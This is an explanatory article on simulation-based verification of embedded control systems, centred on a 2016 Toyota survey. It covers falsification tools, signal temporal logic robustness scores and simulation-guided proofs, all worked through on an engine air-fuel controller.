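# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and co-authors on simulation-based verification of embedded control systems

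## The survey and its case for searching for failures

An embedded control system is software on a built-in computer that controls a physical device, such as an engine, an aircraft or an insulin pump. Engineers call the device the plant and the software the controller. A closed-loop model contains both, each reacting to the other. More broadly, a cyber-physical system is any system whose performance depends on software and physical processes acting on each other. Checking the code of such a system is not enough, because a controller can do what its programmer intended and still let an engine run with too much fuel.

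In December 2016, five Toyota engineers, including Kapinski and Deshmukh, published *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, an overview of ways to check such systems, for the control engineers who read *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. They argued that proofs covering every possible behaviour do not scale to detailed industrial designs. They recommended that engineers instead use computers to search for simulations that fail, and use simulation data to help with proofs where a proof is feasible.

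All five worked at the Toyota Technical Center, mostly on powertrains. James Kapinski was a principal engineer who had earlier run his own consulting firm. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Xiaoqing Jin were research engineers trained in computer science. Hisahiro Ito had led the development of a simulator for Toyota's engine and transmission software, and Ken Butts had worked on automotive control since 1982. A year before the survey, the same group had given a conference overview that covered only engines, *Simulation-guided approaches for verification of automotive powertrain control systems* (Deshmukh, Butts and colleagues, 2015). Deshmukh and Kapinski had helped to invent several of the methods the survey describes, so they were not neutral reviewers. Deshmukh later moved to the University of Southern California, where he was an associate professor and co-director of the Center for Autonomy and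 AI by the time he gave the talk *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (Deshmukh, 2025).

### Model-based development

A premium car may carry 100 million lines of code spread over dozens of microprocessors. The amount of code has grown partly because of regulation. For instance, carmakers added systems that recirculate exhaust gas to meet American fuel-economy and emissions rules, and the engine's control unit has to manage this extra hardware.

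Many companies manage this with model-based development, which engineers usually draw as a letter V. The requirements, which describe how the system must behave, are at the top left. Designers turn them into a control design model, then add practical details such as sampling rates and actuator limits to get a specification model. From that they produce code, by hand or automatically. They then move up the right arm, loading the code onto the real hardware and finally connecting the hardware to the real plant. Each item on the left defines what its counterpart on the right should do, so an engineer can trace a failed test back to the model or requirement it contradicts. Simulation is most valuable on the left arm, where there may be no engine to run yet.

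Kapinski and colleagues assume that a fault caught on the left arm costs less to repair. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) support this assumption in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a study of hardware-and-software projects of the kind that produce spacecraft and military aircraft. They estimated that a requirements error that costs one unit to fix when engineers catch it immediately costs 3 to 8 units at design, 21 to 78 at integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. However, one of their three methods used a hypothetical project, and the range for operation is very wide.

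Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) doubt the rule altogether. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, they looked at 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing issues late did not take consistently or substantially more effort. They also complained that the data behind many older studies were no longer available to check. However, their software projects all followed one development process, and an engine controller is closer to the spacecraft, since a late change can mean another round of tests with hardware. The direction of the effect is believable for Toyota, but the exact multiples deserve less trust.

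### Testing, verification and falsification

In the survey, *M* is either a model of the system or the physical system itself. *P* is the set of allowed parameters, *U* is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ (psi) is the requirement. Each choice of parameters *p* and input *u*, usually a signal that varies over time, produces one behaviour, Φ(*M*, *p*, *u*). The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

- Testing means choosing finitely many parameters and inputs and determining whether the resulting behaviours satisfy ψ.
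- Verification means proving that Φ(*M*, *p*, *u*) ⊨ ψ for every *p* in *P* and every *u* in *U*, even when there are infinitely many.
- Falsification means finding one *p* in *P* and one *u* in *U* for which Φ(*M*, *p*, *u*) does not satisfy ψ. That pair is a counterexample.

Testing and falsification both run simulations, but a tester checks a fixed list of cases, while a falsification tool can search all of *P* and *U*. The tool chooses each new simulation based on how close earlier ones came to violating the requirement.

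According to the survey, a system remains "almost everywhere, untested" however many tests it passes. The survey's running example is a Toyota model of an engine's air-fuel controller, with engine speeds between 900 and 4,000 revolutions per minute. Suppose the only input is a constant speed in that range, and an engineer simulates every whole number, which takes 3,101 runs. All of them could pass even if a fault appears between 2,400.2 and 2,400.7. Testing every tenth of a revolution would catch that fault, but narrower gaps would remain after any finite number of runs. Mathematically, the tested speeds are isolated points with a total length of zero, so the untested speeds still account for the entire length of the range.

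The remark is correct but a little harsh, because many physical responses vary smoothly, and an engineer who has seen good behaviour at 2,400 and 2,401 has some reason to expect it in between. The inference can fail for control software, which switches between modes, so that two nearly identical inputs can lead to quite different behaviour. In *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues (2015) described a model that fails only when four signals exceed 90 while four others stay below 10. They estimated the chance of that combination at about one in a hundred million.

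Verification and falsification are logically the same question, because the requirement holds for every choice of *p* and *u* exactly when no counterexample exists. A complete answer to either task therefore answers both, but practical tools often do not reach one. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later book chapter by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, describes both as best-effort searches, one for a proof and the other for a counterexample, either of which may find nothing. A proof tool that overestimates what a system can do may reject a correct design. A falsification tool that runs out of time before finding a counterexample has not shown that none exists. When it does find one, the engineer gets a specific parameter setting and input to replay and debug, which is a large part of falsification's appeal in industry.

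### The case against relying on proof

The most general objection to proof is theoretical. An engine controller is a hybrid system, in which pressures and speeds change continuously while the software switches between modes such as startup and normal running. Verifying hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can take an arbitrary hybrid system and an arbitrary formal requirement and always return the right answer. As Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan recount, the question of which states a system can reach is decidable for timed automata, whose continuous variables are all clocks running at the same rate, but it becomes undecidable if even one clock can pause.

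Undecidability is a weaker argument for searching for failures than it seems, because it rules out only a procedure that works for all systems, and an engineer needs an answer about one. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan themselves note that over-approximation works in many practical cases. A tool computes a set that is certain to contain every reachable state, and if that set contains no unsafe states, the design is safe. Ordinary software verification is also undecidable in general, yet Kapinski and colleagues report that Astrée, a tool that proves C programs free of run-time errors, has analyzed the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, though freedom from run-time errors is a much narrower property than flying the aircraft correctly. The theorem also limits falsification, because a search that could always tell when no counterexample exists would solve the undecidable problem.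 Falsification tools therefore do not guarantee that they can establish that there are no counterexamples.

The stronger objections are about scale and modelling. Kapinski and colleagues went through the proof tools of 2016 and found a serious restriction in each:

| Tool | Restriction in 2016 |
|---|---|
| SpaceEx | Continuous behaviour must follow affine equations (linear plus a constant), with flat-sided regions setting where modes switch |
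| UPPAAL | Every continuous variable must be a clock that advances at rate 1 |
| Flow* | The differential equations must be polynomials in the state variables |
| C2E2 | The designer must supply discrepancy functions, which bound how fast two behaviours can drift apart |
| Simulink Design Verifier | Proofs cover only discrete-time controllers with no plant attached |

Real engine models break most of these conditions at once. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues listed large look-up tables, variable time delays, and old code that nobody can inspect as common causes. In the air-fuel model, exhaust gas takes time to travel from the engine to the sensor that measures it, and that time changes with the state of the engine. Representing this delay exactly with ordinary differential equations would take infinitely many state variables. One of the survey's tools searched a version without the delay that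 has only seven, so size alone doesn't explain why proof tools can't handle such a model.

Preparing a model for proof also takes labour. Toyota's designers build their models in Simulink, a commercial block-diagram language without a complete public definition of what every block means. Many proof tools need the model in their own format, so someone has to rebuild it, often by hand, and may introduce new errors. In an earlier Toyota position paper, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues identified the format of industrial models as an obstacle. They also called it nearly impossible to simplify a complex design faithfully while keeping the proof valid.

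In *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues at the parent company (2016) reported that it took 560 minutes of work to apply model checking, an automated method that examines all behaviours of a piece of software, to a single module. Half of that time went into working out what the tool's counterexamples meant for the real system. Leaving out the plant also produced unrealistic results. In a later trial, the model checker had no information about the module's surroundings and returned a failure that required an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, about three and a half times the pressure at sea level.

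One of the survey's complaints is that control engineers are often unused to temporal logic, the formal language proof tools use for requirements about behaviour over time. This does not favour falsification, because simulation-based tools have the same problem, as Kapinski and colleagues concede.

They sum up the trade-offs in a chart, which they call subjective. The horizontal axis shows how exhaustively a technique accounts for a model's behaviours, and the vertical axis shows how large and detailed a model it can handle. Plain simulation is at the top left because it works on any model but covers only one behaviour at a time. Model checking and theorem proving are at the bottom right. Reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach, is also low and to the right, but a little short of the edge because it may not cover unlimited time. Falsification and simulation-guided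 proof are in the middle.

The chart places falsification in the middle by how widely it searches, which is useful to know but differs from what it can guarantee. A finished proof covers infinitely many behaviours, however much simulation went into finding it, whereas a falsification run that finds no fault has covered only a finite number. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues put this more bluntly on their slides, where they labelled falsification "Not verification, no guarantees of completeness", apart from guarantees about probability or an unlimited search.

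Progress along the vertical axis since 2016 has also been uneven. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan report reachability analysis for linear differential equations with up to millions of variables and for linear hybrid systems with many hundreds. For nonlinear systems, such as engines, they report a few tens, and look-up tables were still among the unsupported features. A statistical approach can handle such features, but its conclusions are not certain. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017) simulated code generated from the most complicated of Toyota's powertrain models, including its delays and look-up tables, and drew a conclusion about at least 98% of the model's possible initial operating conditions.

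### Incomplete requirements and inexact models

Proof and search both need a requirement to check, and the survey describes two views of where it comes from. In the software-centric view, the written requirements define correct behaviour completely. The designer builds a model, simulates it, repairs whatever violates the requirements, and moves on once a chosen number of simulations pass. In the system-centric view, the requirements are only part of what the engineers know. They also have informal expectations of how the device should behave, and they keep correcting both the expectations and the requirements as they test the assembled system.

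Kapinski and colleagues favour the second approach for any system that includes a plant. Engineers cannot foresee every way in which physical parts and their surroundings will interact, so they cannot write requirements that cover every interaction. Some expectations are also hard to state formally. Their example is a weight on a spring with a damper. An engineer can easily specify how far the weight may overshoot and how soon it must settle. The engineer also expects the motion to look smooth and nearly sinusoidal, but the usual formal languages have no convenient way to express that. Tests on the real spring may then show that its response is not proportional to its load, and that the specified settling time was never achievable.

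Industrial records support them. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* covers an automotive project at Bosch in which engineers reported 588 defects in the requirements over four and a half years; 61% came from requirements that were incorrect or incomplete. Oded Maler, a computer scientist who helped create the temporal logic that these tools use, thought the problem was fundamental to verification. He wrote in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that verification presupposes a very faithful model, formal requirements that really separate good behaviour from bad, and a system small enough to compute with. He thought the first two conditions rarely hold outside some hardware and software components, though he noted that airplanes still fly most of the time.

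His point that models are inexact matters as much as the one about requirements. An engine has no equivalent of the chain of exact descriptions that links a program's source code to transistors. It differs from its model because of machining tolerances, imperfect materials and wrong assumptions about the weather. Modellers also leave out effects they judge unimportant, and the simulator adds numerical error. Designers can use robust control techniques to build in some tolerance for these differences, but Kapinski and colleagues find the techniques hard to apply to nonlinear plants with delays and saturating actuators.

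This does not make search better than proof, since both depend on the model and the requirements. A proof about an inaccurate model guarantees nothing about the engine, and a counterexample from the same model may never occur on the road. If a requirement omits some dangerous behaviour, neither the proof tool nor the search will check for it. But falsification makes such mistakes easier to discover. An engineer can replay a counterexample on a test bench to see whether it is real, or notice something odd in the simulated signals that no requirement covers. No single experiment can confirm a proof in the same way.

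### The "barbaric" trade-off

Deshmukh gave his own version of the case in April 2019, at a conference session in memory of Maler. *Simulation-Based and Data-Driven Reasoning for CPS* (Deshmukh, 2019) lists three ways to find out whether bad things can happen: build models and prove things about them, build models and test them extensively, or test the finished product in the world. A mathematical purist mostly wants the first, while someone committed to model-based development never wants to depend on the third. Deshmukh called the second, virtual testing, the "barbaric" trade-off.

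Deshmukh used the word "barbaric" fondly. It came from Maler's circle, where it described crude methods that worked on general, real-world models. He wrote "Real models are ugly!" over a picture of an industrial model and, beside it, that formal verification was out of reach. He also retold a cartoon from Maler's essay in which a control engineer says "it is trivial" and a theoretical computer scientist replies "it is undecidable!" His case for simulation was mostly practical. Engineers already use simulators every day, simulation scales very well, and the software that computes a simulation can also report how sensitive the result is to small changes.

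His evidence on undecidability could not support a claim as strong as "out of reach," and he did not treat that claim as a reason to give up on proof. In the talk, he praised methods that turn simulations into safety proofs, and he ended by saying that no one has to choose between interesting mathematics and barbaric methods with many uses. Two of the techniques in the 2016 survey also aim at proofs, and both are built on simulation data.

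Yamaguchi and colleagues had by then combined model checking with simulation-based search at Toyota, on an engine controller with 300,000 lines of C code and one planted fault. They first used simulations to learn which input values a module actually receives, which ruled out the impossible air pressure. They then used a model checker to look for a failure of the module within those ranges, and a simulation-based search to try to cause that failure in the complete system. The search succeeded, and the combined method took over 20 minutes less than falsification alone.

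## How a falsification tool searches for a failing input

Several falsification tools, including the simulation-based search that exposed Toyota's planted fault, work in much the same way. Kapinski and colleagues explain them using the air-fuel controller as an example, and ran four of them on it.

### The fuel-control model

A petrol engine's catalytic converter cleans the exhaust well only if the engine burns air and fuel in close to one particular ratio. The controller is designed to hold that ratio, λ (lambda), at a reference value. One sensor measures the ratio in the exhaust, and another the air flowing into the engine. The controller uses these readings to calculate how much fuel to inject, combining a prediction of the incoming air with a correction for past errors.

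The model takes two external inputs, the throttle angle and the engine speed. The driver sets the throttle angle, which ranges from 0 to about 61 degrees in normal driving, while the engine speed stays constant during each simulation. After a sudden throttle change, the exhaust delay causes the controller to briefly correct an out-of-date ratio. The exhaust sensor may be wrong by up to 1%, which the model represents by multiplying the sensor's reading by a constant between 0.99 and 1.01. The model has similar error terms for the fuel injector and the air-flow sensor, but the survey's experiments set both errors to zero.

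The controller has modes for startup, normal running, high power and sensor faults. In the experiments, it switches from startup to normal at second 10. The ratio then has one second to settle and must stay within 2% of its reference value from second 11 to second 50.

### Turning the requirement into a score

A search needs to know how close each simulation came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL), the language Maler helped to create, makes this possible. Let μ(t) be the relative deviation of the air-fuel ratio at time t, so that μ = 0.01 means the ratio is 1% too high. In STL the requirement is

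□[11,50] (|μ(t)| < 0.02)

The box means "always", and the numbers in square brackets give the period in seconds. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually", or at least once during the period. Engineers can nest these operators, for example to require that whenever a signal jumps, it settles within two seconds.

STL also gives every simulated behaviour a number, its robustness, written ρ (rho). The number is positive if the behaviour meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, define it by building up from the smallest parts of a formula:

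| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| Atom, f(x) > 0 | The value of f(x) at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) at time t |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | The smaller of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂) at time t |
| □[a,b] φ | The smallest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | The largest ρ(φ) between t + a and t + b |

The fuel requirement has one atom, which is equivalent to 0.02 − |μ(t)| > 0. The "always" rule takes the smallest value of that expression over the period:

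ρ = min (0.02 − |μ(t)|), for t from 11 to 50

The robustness of a simulation is 0.02 minus the largest deviation at any moment. If the deviation peaks at 0.015, the robustness is +0.005 and the simulation passes, but if it peaks at 0.021, the robustness is −0.001 and the tool has found a counterexample.

Behavior outside the period a requirement covers does not affect the score. In an example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One simulated car reaches 119.6 by second 20 and passes 120 shortly afterwards, but it still meets the requirement, with a robustness of about +0.4. Another reaches 120.2 at second 20 and fails, with a robustness of about −0.2.

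According to Deshmukh, before Toyota's engineers used STL, a chief engineer might ask a designer to check a signal on a particular driving pattern in cold weather. The designer would look at the plot and judge it as roughly "uh-oh", "should be okay" or "looks good". In his talk, Deshmukh gave three such plots robustness values of −0.2, 0.01 and 0.2. The middle one is the most useful to a search because it passes but suggests that a similar input may fail.

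"Nearby" here refers to the output. A robustness of +0.005 means that the air-fuel ratio could shift by another half percentage point without breaking the requirement. The engineer can't tell from this number how far the throttle would have to move to cause that shift, or whether any throttle movement could.

### The search loop

The engineer gives the tool a closed-loop model, a requirement and the allowed ranges of the inputs and parameters. The tool then repeats a short cycle:

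1. It describes each input signal by a few numbers, usually the signal's values at chosen times, called control points. It fills in the rest of the signal by a fixed rule, such as holding each value until the next point or drawing straight lines between them.
2. It simulates the model with that input and those parameters.
3. It computes the robustness of the result.
4. If the robustness is negative, it stops and reports the input and parameters as a counterexample.
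5. Otherwise an optimiser uses the scores so far to choose new numbers, and the cycle starts again. The tool gives up when it has used its budget of simulations.

For example, with three control points and a ten-second simulation, the optimiser chooses the input's values at seconds 0, 5 and 10, so it searches over three numbers instead of an infinite set of signals.

The optimiser can't rely on calculus because it usually has no equation linking the input to the score, and the minimums and maximums in the robustness rules create sharp corners. Many tools therefore use methods that need only the scores. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the input and keeps those that lower the score, but it sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can escape a point where every small change raises the score. The Nelder–Mead method keeps a small set of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst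 one, which gradually moves the set towards lower scores.

Both methods work poorly when the score is flat. In the model that fails only when eight signals are all in the right narrow ranges, for example, getting seven of them right may not improve the score. Deshmukh and colleagues found no failure in it after 3,000 simulations with S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool. Their own tool, SITAR, searches a grid of values and keeps a list of the inputs it has already tried. It found a failure after 233 simulations when they limited each signal to the values 0, 10, 90 and 100.

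That grid was a large hint, because it raised the chance that a single random choice of the eight values would hit the failure from one in 100 million to one in 65,536. Deshmukh and colleagues argued that design engineers could easily supply such values, which is reasonable if the engineers know where the software's thresholds are. SITAR also found the failure with an evenly spaced grid, but needed 2,058 simulations.

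### What the choice of input signal leaves out

If the first step of the cycle uses too few control points, the tool may be unable to produce the signal that causes the failure, however long it runs. Using too many gives the optimiser too many numbers to search.

Deshmukh and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that fails when its input falls at a certain rate during a certain two-second window. S-TaLiRo found no failure in 2,000 simulations with two control points or in another 2,000 with four. With eight, it found the failure after 17 simulations. An engineer who didn't already know about the fault would have had little reason to choose eight. SITAR avoids some of this guesswork by starting with a coarse signal and adding control points during the search, for instance in the middle of the longest gap between existing points.

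For most of the fuel-control runs, Kapinski and colleagues restricted the throttle to a pulse train, which jumps back and forth between two levels at a regular interval. The height of the pulses, up to about 61 degrees, and their period, between 5 and 10 seconds, describe the whole signal. With the engine speed and the sensor error, the tool has only four numbers to search over.

Pulses are a sensible guess because sudden throttle changes are hard on a controller that receives its measurements late. But a driver may also press the pedal halfway and then fully, ease it down slowly, or lift off twice in quick succession, and a regular pulse train includes none of these. A counterexample that uses pulses is still valid because a pulse train is an allowed input, but if the search finds nothing, the engineer has learned little about other kinds of driving. *Falsification Problems*, a note on the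 same Toyota model from ASU's CPS Lab, widens the search by letting the height and period of the pulses vary within a run, as well as the moments when the throttle rises and falls.

Allowing a wider range of input signals can also keep the optimiser from finding a failure. Dreossi and colleagues, who included Deshmukh and Kapinski, let the throttle take a new value every second on the fuel-control model. In ten runs of up to 5,000 simulations each, S-TaLiRo never found an input that violated the 2% requirement, although it did in the 2016 survey with pulse trains. The comparison isn't exact, because the engine speed ranged only from 900 to 1,100 revolutions per minute in Dreossi's earlier study and up to 4,000 in the survey. Still, S-TaLiRo probably succeeded in the survey partly because of the signal the engineers chose.

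### Four tools on the same controller

S-TaLiRo and Breach both follow the cycle above. In the survey, S-TaLiRo used simulated annealing with a limit of 1,000 simulations, and Breach used Nelder–Mead. Breach computes robustness more efficiently and allows unevenly spaced control points, so an engineer can concentrate them where trouble seems likely. Deshmukh explained in his talk on "barbaric" methods that the name Breach comes from "barbaric reachability".

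RRT-REX builds the input piece by piece by growing a tree of partial simulations. Each node is a state of the model, and each branch is a short simulation with one throttle value. To extend the tree, RRT-REX picks a target state in a poorly explored region. It then continues the simulation from whichever of the existing nodes closest to that target has the lowest estimated robustness. Choosing nodes with low robustness steers the search towards failure, while targeting poorly explored regions keeps it from getting stuck in one promising area.

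The tool measures its coverage by star discrepancy, which compares the share of visited states that lie in a box with the share of the space the box occupies. If a box takes up a tenth of the space but contains half of the states, the difference is 0.4. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference among all boxes that start from one fixed corner of the space. A lower value means more even coverage.

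A partial simulation can show that an "always" requirement is broken, because nothing later can undo a deviation of more than 2%. RRT-REX can therefore stop early, and the survey's example ends at second 20. With the throttle free to change every second, RRT-REX broke the 2% requirement in all ten runs. The same design is a disadvantage when a requirement concerns a single moment. Dreossi and colleagues also tested a limit on the average error at exactly second 50. RRT-REX failed to break it in 1,000 steps, while S-TaLiRo needed ten simulations on average.

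S3CAM starts with very short simulation segments that don't join up. It runs one segment, jumps to a random state near the segment's end, and runs another from there. Once a chain of segments leads from an allowed starting state to a failure, the tool shrinks the gaps or shortens the segments, and it tests promising chains with a complete simulation. It must be able to read and set every state variable, so it can't handle the exhaust delay. Kapinski and colleagues replaced the delay with a simple approximation for both of their attempts with S3CAM.

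| Tool | Throttle signal | Largest sensor error | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-TaLiRo | Pulse train | 1% | 11–50 s | Failure found in about 400 s |
| Breach | Pulse train | 1% | 11–50 s | Failure found in about 30 s |
| RRT-REX | New value every 2.5 s after second 10 | 1% | 10–50 s | Failure found in 325 s on average over ten trials |
| S3CAM, first attempt | Pulse train | 1% | Up to 50 s | Ran out of memory |
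| S3CAM, second attempt | Pulse train | 2% | Up to 15 s | Failure found in about 30 s |

S3CAM's first attempt used segments of a hundredth of a second, so a chain covering the full 50 seconds needed 5,000 of them. The second attempt was on a much easier problem, because the shorter simulation needed fewer segments and the sensor error alone could be as large as the deviation that the requirement allows. The result shows that the method can work on a model of this kind, but the counterexample doesn't apply to the original problem. The survey's maturity ratings reflect this. On a five-point scale, S-TaLiRo and Breach get a 4, RRT-REX a 3 and S3CAM's method a 2.

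The other three tools did break the requirement on the model with its delay, which is an achievement because the delay and look-up tables rule out most proof tools. Their times are a poor basis for ranking them. RRT-REX had many more throttle signals to choose from, and its period is printed as starting at second 10, which would include the switch to normal mode, although the counterexample in the survey's plot does exceed 2% after second 11. Breach was over ten times faster than S-TaLiRo, but the survey doesn't give the number of simulations for either, so it is unclear whether Breach chose better inputs or computed the scores faster.

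The runs also don't show whether the guidance helped, because Kapinski and colleagues didn't report a purely random search. With only four numbers to choose, random guessing might have found the failure just as quickly. The comparison would have been easy to make, because S-TaLiRo includes uniform random sampling as a built-in option. The yearly competition for these tools now includes a random baseline, as Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*.

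### Mining requirements from a model

The same loop can help when nobody has written down an exact requirement. The engineer supplies a template with an unknown value, such as "from second 11 to second 50, the deviation always stays below c". The tool runs some simulations and finds the smallest c that fits them all. Because raising c can only make this requirement easier to meet, the tool can find that value quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

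The tool then tries to falsify its proposal. Suppose the first simulations peak at a deviation of 0.012 and the tool proposes a limit just above that. If the search finds an input that produces 0.017, the tool raises the limit and searches again. It stops when it can't find another counterexample or reaches a set number of rounds. Deshmukh reported that this process took seven hours to find the worst overshoot in a prototype diesel engine controller with about 4,000 Simulink blocks.

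"Worst" here means the worst the search found, and the true limit may be higher. A mined requirement also describes what the design does, which may not be what it should do. An engineer who expected a deviation of at most 1% and gets back 1.7% has learned that the design deviates more than expected, and shouldn't simply adopt 1.7% as the new requirement.

### When one signal hides another

The fuel requirement involves only one quantity, so its robustness is easy to interpret. But many requirements combine several signals, and the robustness rules compare their values without accounting for units. Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem and give engine speed and vehicle speed as an example.

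Suppose a car must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In one simulation the speed peaks at 100 and the engine at 4,000. The margins are 20 and 750, and the "and" rule takes the smaller, so the robustness is 20. If the optimiser then finds an input that takes the engine to 4,700 while the peak speed stays the same, the engine's margin falls to 50 but the robustness is still 20. The optimiser may therefore abandon this input, even though it is close to causing a failure.

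In this example the signal with small units hides the one with large units. The reverse happens with "or", where robustness is the larger of the two values, and with "if … then" requirements, which are a form of "or". One of the competition's requirements is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. To break it, an input must keep the engine slow and still make the car go too fast. If the engine peaks at 3,400, the robustness is 400 whether the car is crawling or well over 35.

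A tool called ForeSee chooses one part of the formula to score numerically and treats the other parts as true or false, which avoids comparing the two numbers. In the first example, it could try to raise the engine speed alone, so the move from 4,000 to 4,700 would count as a large improvement.

The right part of the formula to focus on isn't known beforehand, so ForeSee treats the formula as a tree of smaller formulas and tries different routes through it. It optimises briefly along each route, then returns more often to those with better scores while still trying the others occasionally. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is also common in game-playing programs. Some simulations go to parts of the formula that don't help find a failure. That is reasonable when the ordinary score would have hidden the failure, but the search brings no benefit for a requirement with a single signal,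 such as the 2% limit on the air-fuel ratio.

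## How simulations can help to prove a design safe

Duggirala, Fan and colleagues say in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* that a proof is worth seeking even after a long falsification search, mainly because only a proof can rule out failures in a model. The 2016 survey describes two ways of using simulations to help find a proof.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom. Its energy always falls, so nobody has to calculate its path to know where it will end up. A Lyapunov function applies the same reasoning to other systems. It gives every state of the system a number, v, which must meet two conditions in some region around an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays put:

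- v is positive everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, where it is zero.
- As the system moves, v falls everywhere in the region except at the equilibrium, where its rate of change is zero.

If both conditions hold, the system settles at the equilibrium from any starting state close enough to it. The engineer can check these conditions without solving the system's equations.

The same function can prove safety, using the set of all states where v is at most some chosen number l. If this set lies inside the region, no behaviour that starts in it can leave, because v would have to rise. If the set also contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever. A function used this way is called a barrier certificate.

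As an illustration, take a system with a single variable that follows dx/dt = −x + x³, and try v = x². By the chain rule,

dv/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴

This derivative is negative when |x| is between 0 and 1. Suppose the system starts with |x| at most 0.5 and becomes unsafe at |x| = 0.95. The set where v ≤ 0.81, or |x| ≤ 0.9, contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. Because v never increases in this set, the system stays safe for all time from every starting state. But at x = 1.1 the derivative is about +0.51, so v = x² fails as a Lyapunov function on any region that extends that far.

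### Using simulations to find the function

For a real controller, nobody can guess v by looking at the equations. Kapinski and colleagues describe a loop that searches for it:

1. The engineer picks a template, a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients. In the survey it is a sum of squares, which can never be negative.
2. The tool simulates the system and writes down the two conditions at the states it visits. Each state gives linear constraints on the coefficients.
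3. A linear program, a standard calculation for such constraints, finds coefficients that satisfy all of them. This gives a candidate function.
4. An optimiser searches for states where the candidate breaks the conditions. Any that it finds become new constraints, and the linear program runs again.
5. A solver such as dReal then checks the candidate over the whole region. It either confirms that no state breaks the conditions or returns a counterexample for the next round.

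The constraints are linear in the template's coefficients even when the system is nonlinear, because the tool first substitutes numbers for the state. In the illustration, take the template v = ax² + bx⁴, without requiring it to be a sum of squares. At x = 0.5, the second condition becomes −0.375a − 0.1875b < 0. At x = 1.1, it becomes roughly 0.508a + 1.230b < 0. The values a = 1 and b = −0.5 satisfy both, and they keep v positive at both states.

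This new candidate looks better than x², but it is also wrong. Its derivative is −2x²(1 − x²)², which is negative almost everywhere but zero at x = 1 and x = −1. A system that starts at either of those points stays there and never returns to 0. A search that samples states could easily miss them, since every state nearby passes. dReal checks whole intervals of states, so it can't skip a point. No other coefficients would help, so the engineer would have to choose a smaller region.

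Step 4 is also a falsification search, but it tests the candidate function instead of the engine. Only step 5 provides the guarantee. The survey also mentions a symbolic alternative, Mathematica's Reduce command, which can check a candidate but doesn't return a counterexample. Kapinski and Deshmukh took a different approach in an earlier paper on systems that move in discrete time steps, *Discovering Forward Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. They worked out how densely the tested states must lie for a finite number of tests to amount to a proof.

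### A proof for the fuel controller

The survey reports one proof of this kind for the fuel-control model. The tool took 1,413.73 seconds to find a candidate barrier certificate, using simulations that explored 258,078 states. dReal then verified it in 1,157.42 seconds, for a total of about 43 minutes. The result holds for unlimited time, whereas the falsification runs stopped at 50 seconds.

To get the proof, Kapinski and colleagues had to simplify the problem considerably:

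| | Problem given to S-TaLiRo and Breach | Problem in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Pulses of up to about 61° | Constant 15° |
| Engine speed | Any constant from 900 to 4,000 rpm | About 1,910 rpm |
| Error in the exhaust sensor | Up to 1% | None |
| Exhaust delay | Included | Removed |
| Controller | Discrete-time software | Continuous-time approximation |
| Allowed deviation of the air-fuel ratio | 2% | 10% |

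The simplified model has four state variables, and the proof covers only starting states in a small region around the equilibrium.

The proof's largest concession is probably its assumption of a constant throttle, because the falsification tools broke the 2% requirement with sudden throttle changes. The proof shows that the air-fuel ratio stays within 10% of its target after a small disturbance, which is useful but much weaker than the original requirement. The survey rates Lyapunov analysis only 1 out of 5 for maturity, meaning an academic implementation, and lists it as suitable for a single control loop around a plant with one to four state variables.

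### Filling the gaps between simulations

The survey's other approach keeps the simulations and proves something about the behaviours between them. It uses a contraction metric, which is related to the Lyapunov function and shows that any two behaviours of a system approach each other, wherever they are heading. The search for one follows the same loop, except that the unknown is a matrix of polynomials and the constraints need semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation. One such search had found a contraction metric for the four-variable fuel model, again in a small region. According to the survey, engineers could use it to estimate which states the system can reach, and then prove properties from that estimate.

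Discrepancy functions are more flexible because they allow behaviours to drift apart. Such a function gives an upper limit on the distance between two behaviours at each moment, based on their starting states. The limit must shrink to zero as those states get closer together.

The system dx/dt = −x is another example. The distance between any two of its behaviours shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every second. If an engineer simulates it from x = 0.5, every behaviour that starts within 0.1 of that point will be within 0.037 of the simulated one after a second. Five simulations, starting from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, therefore cover every starting state from 0 to 1. The discrepancy function gives a proved bound on the behaviours between simulations, whereas an engineer who relies on ordinary tests has to assume that the system behaves smoothly between them.

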